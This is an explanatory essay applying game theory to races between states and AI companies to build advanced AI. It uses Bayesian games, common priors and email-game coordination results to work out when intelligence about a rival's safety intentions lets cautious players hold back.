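# The value of intelligence about rivals' safety intentions in AI races

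## What is an AI race, and why would a rival's intentions matter?

An AI race is a contest to build a powerful artificial intelligence system first, in which going faster reduces safety. The competitors are states, above all the United States and China, and the companies that develop the most advanced systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their goal is called either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Many people in government and industry expect whoever builds it first to gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage.

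A player in an AI race seldom knows whether its rivals would slow down for safety if it did. It can try to find out by reading what they publish, talking to them or spying on them. Governments call this kind of information intelligence, a meaning unrelated to how capable an AI system is. Its value depends on how it would change what the player does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out that value.

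### Speed against safety

Testing a system for dangerous abilities, releasing it in stages and learning how to control it all take staff, computing power and months that a developer could use to make the system more capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a tax on capability. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Financial Express, argues that OpenAI could lose its lead if it gives its next model six more months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed. The winner would get most of the benefit, but a disaster would hurt everyone, including developers who had been careful.

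Safety and speed do not always conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, reports the counterargument that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so slowing everything down also slows some safety work. Reckless speed could also cause small accidents, which lead to a public backlash and then delay. Neither point changes much for the developer deciding whether to do those six months of testing, because it would still lose six months.

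### Capabilities, intentions and actions

A rival's capabilities are how far along it is and how fast it could go, regardless of its intentions. They include computing power, in which Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. A Chinese official who knew that ratio exactly would have a good idea of how fast the United States could move, but would not know from it whether the United States would slow down if China did.

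A player's safety intentions are how it would trade safety against speed, given what it expects its rival to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly stated such an intention in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. His intention came with a condition about a rival. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that he also wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead over China. President Trump opposed any slowdown and cited the same rivalry as his reason, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

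A rival's actions are easier to see than its intentions, but they are hard to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese AI companies had tried to extract capabilities from its models, according to Financial Express. A company might do that because it is set on winning even if safety suffers, or because it only wants to keep up cheaply.

China's intentions are disputed. Much of Washington assumes that China is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents evidence that this story misrepresents China's priorities and that American technology companies spread it partly because it serves them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint would be a response to a Chinese race that is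 not happening, and might well cause China to start racing.

### A race between two countries

How much such a misjudgement matters depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the race to a game small enough to solve by hand. The three wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace that leaves room for safety and an accelerated pace that gives some of it up. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. Four numbers describe the stakes:

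- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is in a player's own eyes.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still put the technology to use. In a race worth the name, A is larger than B.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It lies between zero and one half. When both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
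- c is the cost of the dangers that acceleration brings, such as an AI that escapes control, terrorists with new weapons, or war between great powers. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates, no matter which of them wins.

Averaging over who wins gives each country's expected payoff. The game looks the same from either side, so one country's payoffs are enough.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff |
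|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5(A + B) |
| Accelerate | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Baseline | Accelerate | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 0.5(A + B) − c |

To solve the game, hold the rival's choice fixed and ask which reply pays more. That reply is the best response.

If the rival accelerates, it has already brought the danger on everyone, so c appears in the payoff to both replies and cancels out. Accelerating too still improves the chance of winning, and that improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is always positive, so accelerating is the best response.

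If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating still adds (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also causes a loss of c that nobody would otherwise have suffered. Whether accelerating is worthwhile depends on which of the two is larger.

If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does best by accelerating, whatever the other does, which makes accelerating a dominant strategy. Both countries therefore accelerate. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, but each ends up with c less than if both had kept to the baseline. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed.

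If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is smaller than c, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a restrained rival. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, but mutual restraint is now one too, and both countries prefer it. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once either friend has settled in one shop, the other does best to join, so meeting at either shop is stable.

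To illustrate the difference, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, so that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a small and a larger value of c.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, 7 against 6 and 5 against 3. When c is 3, it does better by accelerating only if the rival accelerates too. The prize and the odds are the same in both columns, which differ only in how bad a disaster would be. Learning the rival's plans can therefore change the country's decision only when c is 3.

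The game makes the questionable assumption that c applies in full as soon as anyone accelerates, so a country gains no safety by holding back against a rival that races. If c applied only when an accelerating country won, holding back against such a rival would slightly lower the chance of disaster, and a country that feared disaster enough might do it.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI investment. The countries can then sustain restraint even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the baseline pace earns more than accelerating in the meantime. Threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats can also help, but only if a country can detect the cheating.

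### Which game is the real one?

The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control deal around superintelligence would be unstable because a state could break out of it too easily and would gain too much by doing so. The commentator Hunter Ash added in 2026 that a state can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve to retaliate if attacked, whereas a state that refrains from building superintelligence has no means of retaliating.

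*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes them both, replies with a model much like RAND's. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the harm if the winner loses control of it, and q the chance of that happening. If neither side builds, both get zero. A state that breaks a mutual pause can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). So if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a chance above 10% turns the race into a coordination game, which the post calls a stag hunt. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more.

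That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although losing is what advocates of racing fear most. In the RAND game it does, through B, because restraint leads to a different outcome there. In the post, a mutual pause leaves nobody with superintelligence, so there is no race to lose. In the RAND game, somebody always builds AGI, and a country that keeps to the baseline along with its rival still has an even chance of coming second. Two people can therefore agree about every danger but disagree about which game describes the race, if one thinks a pause would hold and the other thinks it would only prolong the race.

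The threshold also rises with W. One commenter on the post observed that for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely. With a prize that large, restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is much higher. The post's author doubted that heads of government think this way, but was less sure about heads of AI companies.

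Other papers argue against racing from the racers' own premises. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the argument for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower any military on Earth. If so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished, and whoever commanded it could also dominate their own country. States that saw this would prefer that nobody build it and would race only if they expected others to. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

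Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the size of the prize instead. They doubt that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, because rivals may be close behind, may steal the system or may sabotage it. So they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true only of strict dominance. On their numbers, racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a nervous government would still race. Their case against racing therefore depends on their further argument that deterrence and cooperation can make a rival less likely to race.

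More formal models suggest that both camps could be right, at different levels of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At middling risk, both racing and a slower pattern called pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The RAND game has no equivalent of the high-risk case, which arises because the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses therefore makes everyone safer, even while the other firm is still catching up. Roussel and colleagues also find a lopsided case, in which the country in front has enough of a lead to pause and does so, while the one behind races for its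 small chance of overtaking.

In all of these models, the answer depends on how bad and how likely a disaster would be, but none of them measures either, so the decision-maker has to judge both. Even Ash allows that the argument would change for someone who put the chance of doom well above 50%.

### When the two countries disagree about the danger

If c is a matter of judgement, two governments can judge it differently. Abraham and colleagues rule this out in the RAND game by assuming complete information, meaning that both countries know all the payoffs, risks and probabilities, and by giving both the same view of them. They list incomplete information and differing perceptions among possible extensions for future work.

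Without that assumption, a country needs to find out what cost its rival assigns to disaster. Suppose that one country puts this cost at 3 and its rival puts it at 1. The first would keep to the baseline if its rival did too, but the rival accelerates whatever the first does, so the first does best to accelerate as well. The cost that a rival assigns to disaster determines which game it is playing. This cost is part of what game theorists call the rival's type, which the rival knows but others can only estimate.

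A country can trust a rival too much or too little. If a country with c at 3 trusts a rival of the other sort and keeps to the baseline, it gets 1 when it could have had 3. If it distrusts a rival that is just as worried as itself, and accelerates while that rival holds back, it gets 5 when it could have had 6. That is a small loss for the country, but the rival falls from 6 to 1.

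## How is doubt about a rival modelled?

A country that does not know its rival's type has to act on a guess, and so does the rival. Whether the United States should hold back depends on how much it thinks China fears a disaster, and also on what China thinks of the United States, because China will sprint if it expects the United States to. So the United States has to guess what China guesses about it, then what China guesses about that guess, and so on without end.

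In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) blamed this endless regress for how little game theorists had said about such situations. They had regarded the problem as insurmountable, according to the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel economics prize, which Harsanyi shared. His solution, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968, replaced the game with an equivalent one in which the regress does not arise.

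### Harsanyi's method

The replacement takes four steps.

1. Give each player a set of possible types. A type covers whatever the player knows and its rival does not: its payoffs, its resources and what it has found out about the rival. Harsanyi's example is two firms that compete on price. Each knows its own costs but not the other's, and does not know how much the other has learned about its own.
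2. Add a first move by "nature", the game theorist's name for chance. Nature draws a type for each player in a lottery, and each player sees only its own.
3. Assume that the odds of the lottery are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. These odds are the common prior.
4. Let each player work out how likely each type of rival is, starting from the common prior and taking account of its own type.

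Harsanyi turned ignorance of a game's rules into ignorance of a single move, which game theory could already handle. The resulting game resembles a card game, in which everyone knows what is in the deck but nobody sees another player's hand. Game theorists say card players have complete but imperfect information, because they know the rules but not every move so far.

Harsanyi offered the lottery as a schematic picture of the social process that produced the players, which here are governments. It represents the view of an outside observer who knows everything that all the players know, but nothing that only some of them know.

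The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the player's own type:

P(rival cautious, given that I am cautious) = P(both cautious) / P(I am cautious)

Suppose nature makes both players cautious 20% of the time and both racing 60% of the time. In the remaining 20%, one player is cautious and the other races, and each is equally likely to be the cautious one. Any given player is then cautious 30% of the time, but a cautious player should put the chance that its rival is also cautious at 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. The types could be correlated like this if, for example, both governments had read the same alarming research. If nature draws the two types independently, a player learns nothing about its rival's type from its own.

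*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) defines a Bayesian Nash equilibrium as one in which every type of every player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the rival's type and what each type of rival would do. A strategy is therefore a plan for all of a player's possible types, such as "keep to the baseline if cautious, accelerate if racing".

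Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explains that a player's plan has to include types the player knows it is not, because the other players do not know which type it is. A cautious government that wants to predict its rival has to consider what the rival expects of it, and the rival cannot rule out that the government is racing.

Doubt about a rival's type does not always matter. Vonk and colleagues describe a defender who threatens retaliation without knowing whether its adversary is protected against it. Under their assumed payoffs, neither a protected nor an unprotected adversary gains by attacking, so knowing which type it faces would not help the defender.

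### A worked example

The same method can add doubt to the RAND game. In this illustration, the first prize is worth 10 more than the second (A − B = 10), and a player at the baseline pace has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates (x = 0.3). The rules also change so that both players incur the disaster cost c only if the winner accelerated, rather than whenever either player does.

Each player is either a cautious type, which puts c at 4, or a racing type, which puts it at 1. The two types are otherwise identical, and each player knows only its own type.

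Each payoff here is measured against what a player gets when both keep to the baseline, so that outcome counts as zero. A player that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, but it also has a 70% chance of losing c, so its payoff is 2 − 0.7c. A player that holds back alone loses 2 and has the same 70% chance of losing c, so its payoff is −2 − 0.7c. If both accelerate, each has a 50% chance of winning, but the winner is certain to have accelerated, so each gets −c.

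| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff | Cautious type (c = 4) | Racing type (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 2 − 0.7c | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | −2 − 0.7c | −4.8 | −2.7 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | −c | −4 | −1 |

A racing type does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 1.3 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 rather than −2.7 if the rival accelerates. Two racing types are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both accelerate and get −1 each, but would each get 0 if both held back.

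A cautious type does best to match its rival. It prefers 0 to −0.8 if the rival holds back, and −4 to −4.8 if the rival accelerates. So it needs to judge how likely the rival is to hold back. Call that probability p. Its expected payoffs are:

- from the baseline, −4.8(1 − p)
- from accelerating, −0.8p − 4(1 − p)

The baseline is at least as good when 0.8p ≥ 0.8(1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 1/2. The cautious type's belief threshold is exactly 1/2 because the two possible mistakes, accelerating against a restrained rival and holding back against an accelerating one, happen to lead to the same loss, 0.8.

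The threshold applies to what the rival will do, not to what type it is. A cautious rival may accelerate because it fears the other side will.

### When restraint is an equilibrium

Suppose each player is cautious with probability q, independently of the other, and is otherwise a racing type. If cautious types keep to the baseline and racing types accelerate, a rival keeps to the baseline exactly when it is cautious, so p equals q. These strategies form an equilibrium only if q is at least 1/2.

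Near that line, a cautious player expects similar payoffs from holding back and accelerating. If 60% of players are cautious, it expects −1.92 from holding back and −2.08 from accelerating, so it holds back. If only 40% are, it expects −2.88 from holding back and −2.72 from accelerating, so it accelerates.

The outcomes differ much more. When each player has a 40% chance of being cautious, cautious players on both sides reason the same way, so everybody accelerates and every cautious player gets −4. In 16% of these races (0.4 × 0.4), both players are cautious and still get −4, although both would have held back if each had been sure the other was cautious.

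Universal acceleration, by contrast, is an equilibrium whatever the value of q. If a cautious player expects every rival to accelerate, p is zero and it does better to accelerate too, even if 99% of players are cautious and everyone knows it. A large share of cautious players makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Both types would prefer the equilibrium with restraint. When 60% are cautious, a cautious player expects −1.92 in that equilibrium instead of −4, and a racing player expects 0.38 instead of −1.

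When q is above 1/2, there is also a third equilibrium, in which cautious players hold back at random, just often enough to keep p at 1/2. This equilibrium is hard to take seriously as a forecast. Aumann doubts that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip. The balance is also fragile, because if p rose slightly above 1/2, every cautious player would want to hold back with certainty.

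The rule that at least half of players must be cautious depends on their types being drawn independently. When types are correlated, the threshold applies to the chance that a cautious player's rival is also cautious. In the earlier lottery, rivals tended to be of the same type, so although only 30% of players were cautious, a cautious player could be two-thirds sure that its rival was too. That is above one half, so restraint by cautious types would be an equilibrium there.

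### Do the players share a prior?

Both players in the example know q and agree on it. Aumann defends this assumption of a common prior, which he calls the only part of the approach that does not follow from treating players as Bayesians. People with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but Aumann thinks people who have always had the same information have no rational basis to disagree.

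Aumann also constructs a zero-sum game in which players with different priors both expect to gain 3, even though one player's gain is the other's loss. This happens because each thinks the outcomes that favour it are more likely. Aumann sees this as a reason to keep the common prior, since dropping it hides the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to study. But two governments that are each confident of winning an AI race would be in much the same position, and a common prior leaves little room for such mutual overconfidence.

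Political scientists have debated whether models of war should assume common priors. In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which of them would win a war, and this disagreement can lead them to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accepted that such models are mathematically consistent but rejected the criticisms of common priors that had motivated Smith and Stam's. Smith and Stam (2006) replied that their departure from the convention was justified. Models can still be useful without the assumption, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that it is not true that "anything can happen" in them.

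In the worked example, one player puts the chance that its rival is cautious at 70%, the rival puts the corresponding chance at 40%, and each knows the other's estimate. The suspicious player accelerates even if it is cautious. The trusting player foresees this, so it accelerates too. The lower estimate therefore determines the outcome, and correcting the higher one would not change it.

It is harder to say what kind of disagreement c represents. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) discusses Aumann's question of why economists let people differ freely in their tastes but not in their probabilities. Aumann's answer is that it makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one's tastes should be. The disaster cost mixes tastes and probabilities, since it depends on both how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is.

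If a rival has a low c because it cares less about the victims, a cautious government that discovers this learns nothing new about the danger. But if the rival has a low c because its engineers have found a reason to think their systems safe, the government should perhaps lower its own c. The worked example leaves out this second possibility by treating each player's c as fixed, whatever that player learns about the other's.

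A model also needs a source for its prior. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, say that the assumption of commonly known odds rarely holds in practice. Their players start with different priors, play the same kind of game repeatedly, and see everyone's type at the end of each round. Under suitable conditions, their behaviour approaches the equilibrium they would have reached had they known the true odds from the start. This result is helpful for repeated decisions, such as setting prices every week, but a race to AGI may happen only once, and nobody announces the players' true types afterwards. An estimate of q therefore has to rest on judgement about a particular rival.

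### More than two types

Real players would not all have c equal to 4 or 1. For any other value, the same comparison gives the belief threshold. Holding back gains 0.7c − 2 against a restrained rival and loses 2 − 0.3c against an accelerating one, so the threshold is 5/c − 0.75.

| Disaster cost c | Lowest chance of rival restraint at which the player holds back |
|---|---|
| 1 | none: it always accelerates |
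| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 7 | none: it always holds back |

A player with c above about 6.7 holds back even against a rival that is certain to accelerate, because holding back leaves a 30% chance that the race ends safely. Neither the original RAND game nor the example with two types includes such a player. If a few are added, universal acceleration may no longer be an equilibrium.

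Suppose c is 7 for 10% of players, 6 for 20%, 5 for 25%, 4 for 25% and 1 for 20%. The players at 7 always hold back, so everyone knows there is at least a 10% chance that a rival will hold back. That is enough for the players at 6 to hold back too, which raises the chance to 30%. The players at 5 then hold back, which raises it to 55%, and that is enough for the players at 4. Only the racing types, at 1, still accelerate.

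Suspicion can spread in the same way. Suppose c is 1 for 10% of players, 3 for 45% and 4 for the other 45%. The players at 1 accelerate, so the chance that a rival holds back is at most 90%. That is too low for the players at 3, so they accelerate too. The chance then falls to at most 45%, which is too low for the players at 4. Everyone accelerates, although 90% of players would have held back if they had been sure their rival would.

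A model with two types is therefore enough to show how a cautious player decides, but it leaves out how much can depend on the players at the extremes. An analyst who sorted every foreign government into "cautious" or "racing" would miss the difference between c = 4 and c = 7.

### Types that change

In Harsanyi's method, nature draws each player's type once, before play begins. Real governments hold elections, replace officials and react to accidents, any of which could change how costly they think a disaster would be. Abraham and colleagues observe that countries and firms regularly update their strategies in response to new information and shifting priorities. Tao and Xu instead have nature draw new types in every round. Seeing a rival's previous type then helps a player learn how likely each type is, but does not reveal the rival's current type.

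A real rival is probably somewhere in between, so what a player knows about it goes out of date. Suppose a cautious player learns for certain that its rival is cautious and would hold back. If a cautious rival has a 20% chance each year of turning into a racing one and never turns back, the chance that it is still cautious is 51% after three years and 41% after four. The discovery would justify restraint for only three years, even though it was accurate when the player made it.

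### Players that are not single minds

Abraham and colleagues assume that each country is a single decision-maker that guides what its firms do. They acknowledge that there are really several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. Amodei and President Trump disagree about slowing down, so a Chinese analyst trying to work out the American type would first have to know whose preferences counted.

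Suppose a rival country has two decision-makers, each with an independent 70% chance of being cautious. If either can order an acceleration alone, the country holds back only if both are cautious. The probability of that is 49%, just below the threshold, so a cautious player should accelerate. If either can instead block an acceleration alone, the country holds back unless both are racing types. The probability of restraint is then 91%, and the cautious player should hold back too. An analyst who knew what each decision-maker wanted, but not whether either could order an acceleration alone or block one alone, could not say which choice was right.

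## When does information make the game effectively complete?

An AI race is a game of complete information if every government's type, meaning how bad it thinks a disaster would be, is common knowledge. Intelligence will probably never achieve this, but it may not have to. The game is effectively complete if governments know enough about each other's types to act as if all types were common knowledge. Whether they know enough depends on how accurate their information is and who else has it.

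### When all types are common knowledge

In the worked example, a cautious player has to weigh two possible rivals, one cautious and one racing, by how likely each is. If both players' types become common knowledge, each player assigns probability 1 to its rival's actual type and only has to find its best response to a rival of that type. The Bayesian game therefore splits into ordinary games, one for each pair of types. The players' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium exactly when they give a Nash equilibrium in each of these games. The prior probabilities of the types still determine how often each game comes up, but they no longer affect how anyone plays it.

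Harsanyi called a game that splits up in this way decomposable and its parts component games. A game can also split only partly. Suppose c is either 4 or 5 for each government if there has been a frightening accident, and either 1 or 4 if there has not. Both governments know whether the accident happened, so they play one of two component games, but neither knows its rival's exact type. After an accident, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because governments with c = 4 and c = 5 both hold back if they expect their rival to. That component game is therefore effectively complete. Without an accident, the uncertainty matters because the rival may be a type that races.

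Harsanyi's method also produces what he called a game with complete information, which often causes confusion. The method puts the players' uncertainty into a form that game theorists can analyse, but does not reduce it. Only information about the actual draw can remove that uncertainty.

### When 40% of players are cautious

If each player independently has a 40% chance of being cautious, everyone accelerates, because a cautious player's threshold is 50%. The table compares this with what happens if both players' types become common knowledge before they choose.

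| Pair of types | How often it occurs | Without information | With types common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 16% | Both accelerate | Both can hold back |
| One cautious, one racing | 48% | Both accelerate | Both accelerate |
| Both racing | 36% | Both accelerate | Both accelerate |

The unsafe-win probability is the chance that an accelerating player wins the race. Without information it is 1, because every player accelerates. If players' types are common knowledge, it falls to 0.84, provided that pairs of cautious players coordinate on the baseline. A cautious player's expected payoff then rises from −4 to −2.4, because 40% of its rivals are also cautious and it gets 0 against them. A racing player gets −1 with or without this information.

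Perfect information about types therefore changes nothing in 84% of races. A cautious player that learns its rival is racing accelerates, as it would have done anyway. The whole benefit comes from pairs of cautious players that would otherwise have raced by mistake, and it shrinks quickly as cautious players become rarer. If only 20% of players were cautious, the unsafe-win probability would fall no further than 0.96.

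### When only one side learns the truth

Suppose the United States and China are both cautious. American intelligence finds out for certain that China is cautious, but China learns nothing about the United States and still thinks there is only a 40% chance that it is cautious. A racing United States would accelerate, so China accelerates too. The United States can work this out, and its best response is also to accelerate, so the unsafe-win probability is still 1.

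Whether China knows about the American discovery makes no difference, because China doubts American intentions, and learning that the United States has good intelligence would not resolve that doubt. Learning the American type could help, and the United States knew its own type all along. In this case, a convincing disclosure of that type would achieve more than the intelligence operation did, if the United States could find a way to make one.

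Two discoveries can be as useless as one if both sides keep them secret. Suppose each country's spies have a 30% chance of learning the rival's type, and neither country can tell whether the other's spies succeeded. Both countries are cautious, and both operations succeed. Each country knows that its rival is cautious, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival has learned nothing and will accelerate out of fear. So each expects restraint with a probability of at most 30%, and accelerates even though it is certain of the other's type.

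### How much certainty is enough?

If each operation's chance of success rises to 90% and both countries know this, a cautious country that discovers a cautious rival can be 90% sure that the rival has made the same discovery. That is well above the threshold, so the country holds back, and so does the rival if its own spies succeeded. The unsafe-win probability falls to about 0.86, close to the 0.84 under common knowledge. The remaining difference comes from cautious pairs in which at least one operation failed.

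Players do not have to be certain of each other's types either. Suppose the two governments jointly appoint inspectors, whose published findings leave each 80% sure that the other is cautious. Each knows that the other has read the same findings and drawn the same conclusion. Cautious governments then hold back, just as they would if they were certain, because 80% is already above their threshold of 50%. The same findings would not be enough for players with c = 3, whose threshold is 92%.

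A government that holds back because it is 80% confident its rival will do the same will still be wrong one time in five, and the rival will then race ahead. Information makes the game effectively complete only when it puts each side's belief above the threshold for holding back if the rival would hold back, and below it if the rival would not. Each side must also be confident that the other's belief is on the correct side of the threshold.

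### Almost common knowledge

Both countries may know that they are both cautious, know that they both know it, and so on for a hundred levels, yet this mutual confidence can still be very different from common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a game in which two players communicate by email that sometimes gets lost. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells it as a story about two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking together, and whose messengers may not get through.

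The same reasoning applies to the race. Suppose everyone knows China is cautious, but the United States has only a 40% chance of being cautious. If the United States is cautious, a hotline automatically sends Beijing a message that a racing United States could not send. Beijing's machine confirms receipt, Washington's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

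1. If China receives no message, the United States is probably racing. The chance that it is cautious and its message got lost is only about 6%, so China accelerates.
2. Suppose the United States is cautious but receives no confirmation. Either its message got lost, which had a 10% chance of happening, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1). So it is 53% likely, or 10/19, that China received nothing and is accelerating. The chance of Chinese restraint is at most 47%, and the United States accelerates.
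3. Suppose China receives the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. By the same sum, it is 53% likely that the confirmation got lost, in which case the United States is accelerating. So China accelerates.
4. The argument repeats for every later message. However many arrive, both countries accelerate.

A more reliable hotline would not solve the problem. If only one message in a million got lost, the machines would typically exchange hundreds of thousands, and each message would add another level of knowledge. But whichever country sent the last message would still think that message slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a sharp discontinuity, in which coordination is an equilibrium under common knowledge but not under any finite number of levels of knowledge.

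The argument depends on how much the players fear a disaster. With c at 4 and a very reliable hotline, the United States would be almost indifferent at step 2, since its threshold is exactly 50%. With c at 3, it would clearly accelerate. With c at 5, its threshold would be 25%, so a 47% chance of Chinese restraint would be enough for it to show restraint too, and the chain of suspicion would end at that step.

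Coordination fails in the theoretical treatment in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, and *Faulty Communication* shows that it also fails with more realistic timing and with more than two players. Real people may not reason this way, however. In the experiment in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), participants tried to coordinate even when they had only a few levels of shared knowledge, which they seemed to treat as common knowledge. If both leaders did this, they would avoid the coordination failure, but a leader who did it alone would hold back while the rival accelerated, which is the worst outcome in the worked example.

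A simpler solution is to switch off the confirmations. If the hotline sends one message and no replies, a cautious United States can be 90% sure that the message arrived, so it holds back, and China holds back if it receives the message. Morris and Shin remark that generals would be foolish to use the long chain when a single message works so well. They add that even the long chain would do no harm if the generals could commit to a plan before it began. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) proposes a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which works as long as messages fail rarely enough.

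Uncertain delays can prevent coordination just as lost messages can. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, but the generals have no synchronised clocks and do not know whether a message took a moment longer than usual. Each waits to be sure that the other has started, so neither ever attacks. Governments planning a joint slowdown could avoid this problem by announcing a date well in advance.

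### Common p-belief

The long chain gives the two countries more levels of knowledge than the single message, yet only the single message lets them coordinate. Counting levels is therefore a poor way to measure how close players are to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure, called common p-belief. Something is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. As *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) explains, they kept the infinite chain but relaxed the requirement at each level from knowledge to belief.

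If each player would strictly lose by departing from an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, the equilibrium also survives when the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1. In the worked example, the required p is the belief threshold.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) proves a more specific result for games structured like the worked example, in which some players always choose one action and the rest want to match their rival. In the race, a cautious player can therefore hold back in equilibrium only if it believes with at least 50% probability that the players have common 50%-belief that both are cautious.

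To apply this test, we only need to find one suitable event, not check infinitely many levels of belief. Whenever the event happens, each player must be at least p sure that it happened and at least p sure that both are cautious. With the single message, the event is the message's arrival. When the message arrives, China is certain that it did and the United States is 90% sure, so they have common 90%-belief that both are cautious. For each case above, the table gives the highest level of common belief when both players are in fact cautious.

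| What the players have learned | Highest common belief that both are cautious |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| One knows the other's type | 40% |
| Both know, after secret operations with a 30% chance of success | 40% |
| At least one message has arrived in the long chain | 47% |
| Both know, after secret operations with a 90% chance of success | 90% |
| The single message has arrived | 90% |
| Types are common knowledge | 100% |

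When c is 4, cautious players can hold back only in the last three cases. If c were 5, they could hold back in all seven, even the one in which they have learned nothing.

Players that are more afraid of a disaster have lower thresholds, and with thresholds below 50% they can coordinate with much worse information. Morris and Shin report that if two players share a prior under which something is true with probability 1 − δ, then for any p below one half, the probability that it is common p-belief is at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), no matter how the players get their information. Suppose cautious players have c at 5, which puts p at 25%, and there is a 90% chance that both players are cautious, so δ is 0.1. The formula then gives at least 85%, so there is an equilibrium in which both hold back at least 85% of the time, even with something as badly designed as the long chain of confirmations.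 At a threshold of 50%, the formula guarantees nothing.

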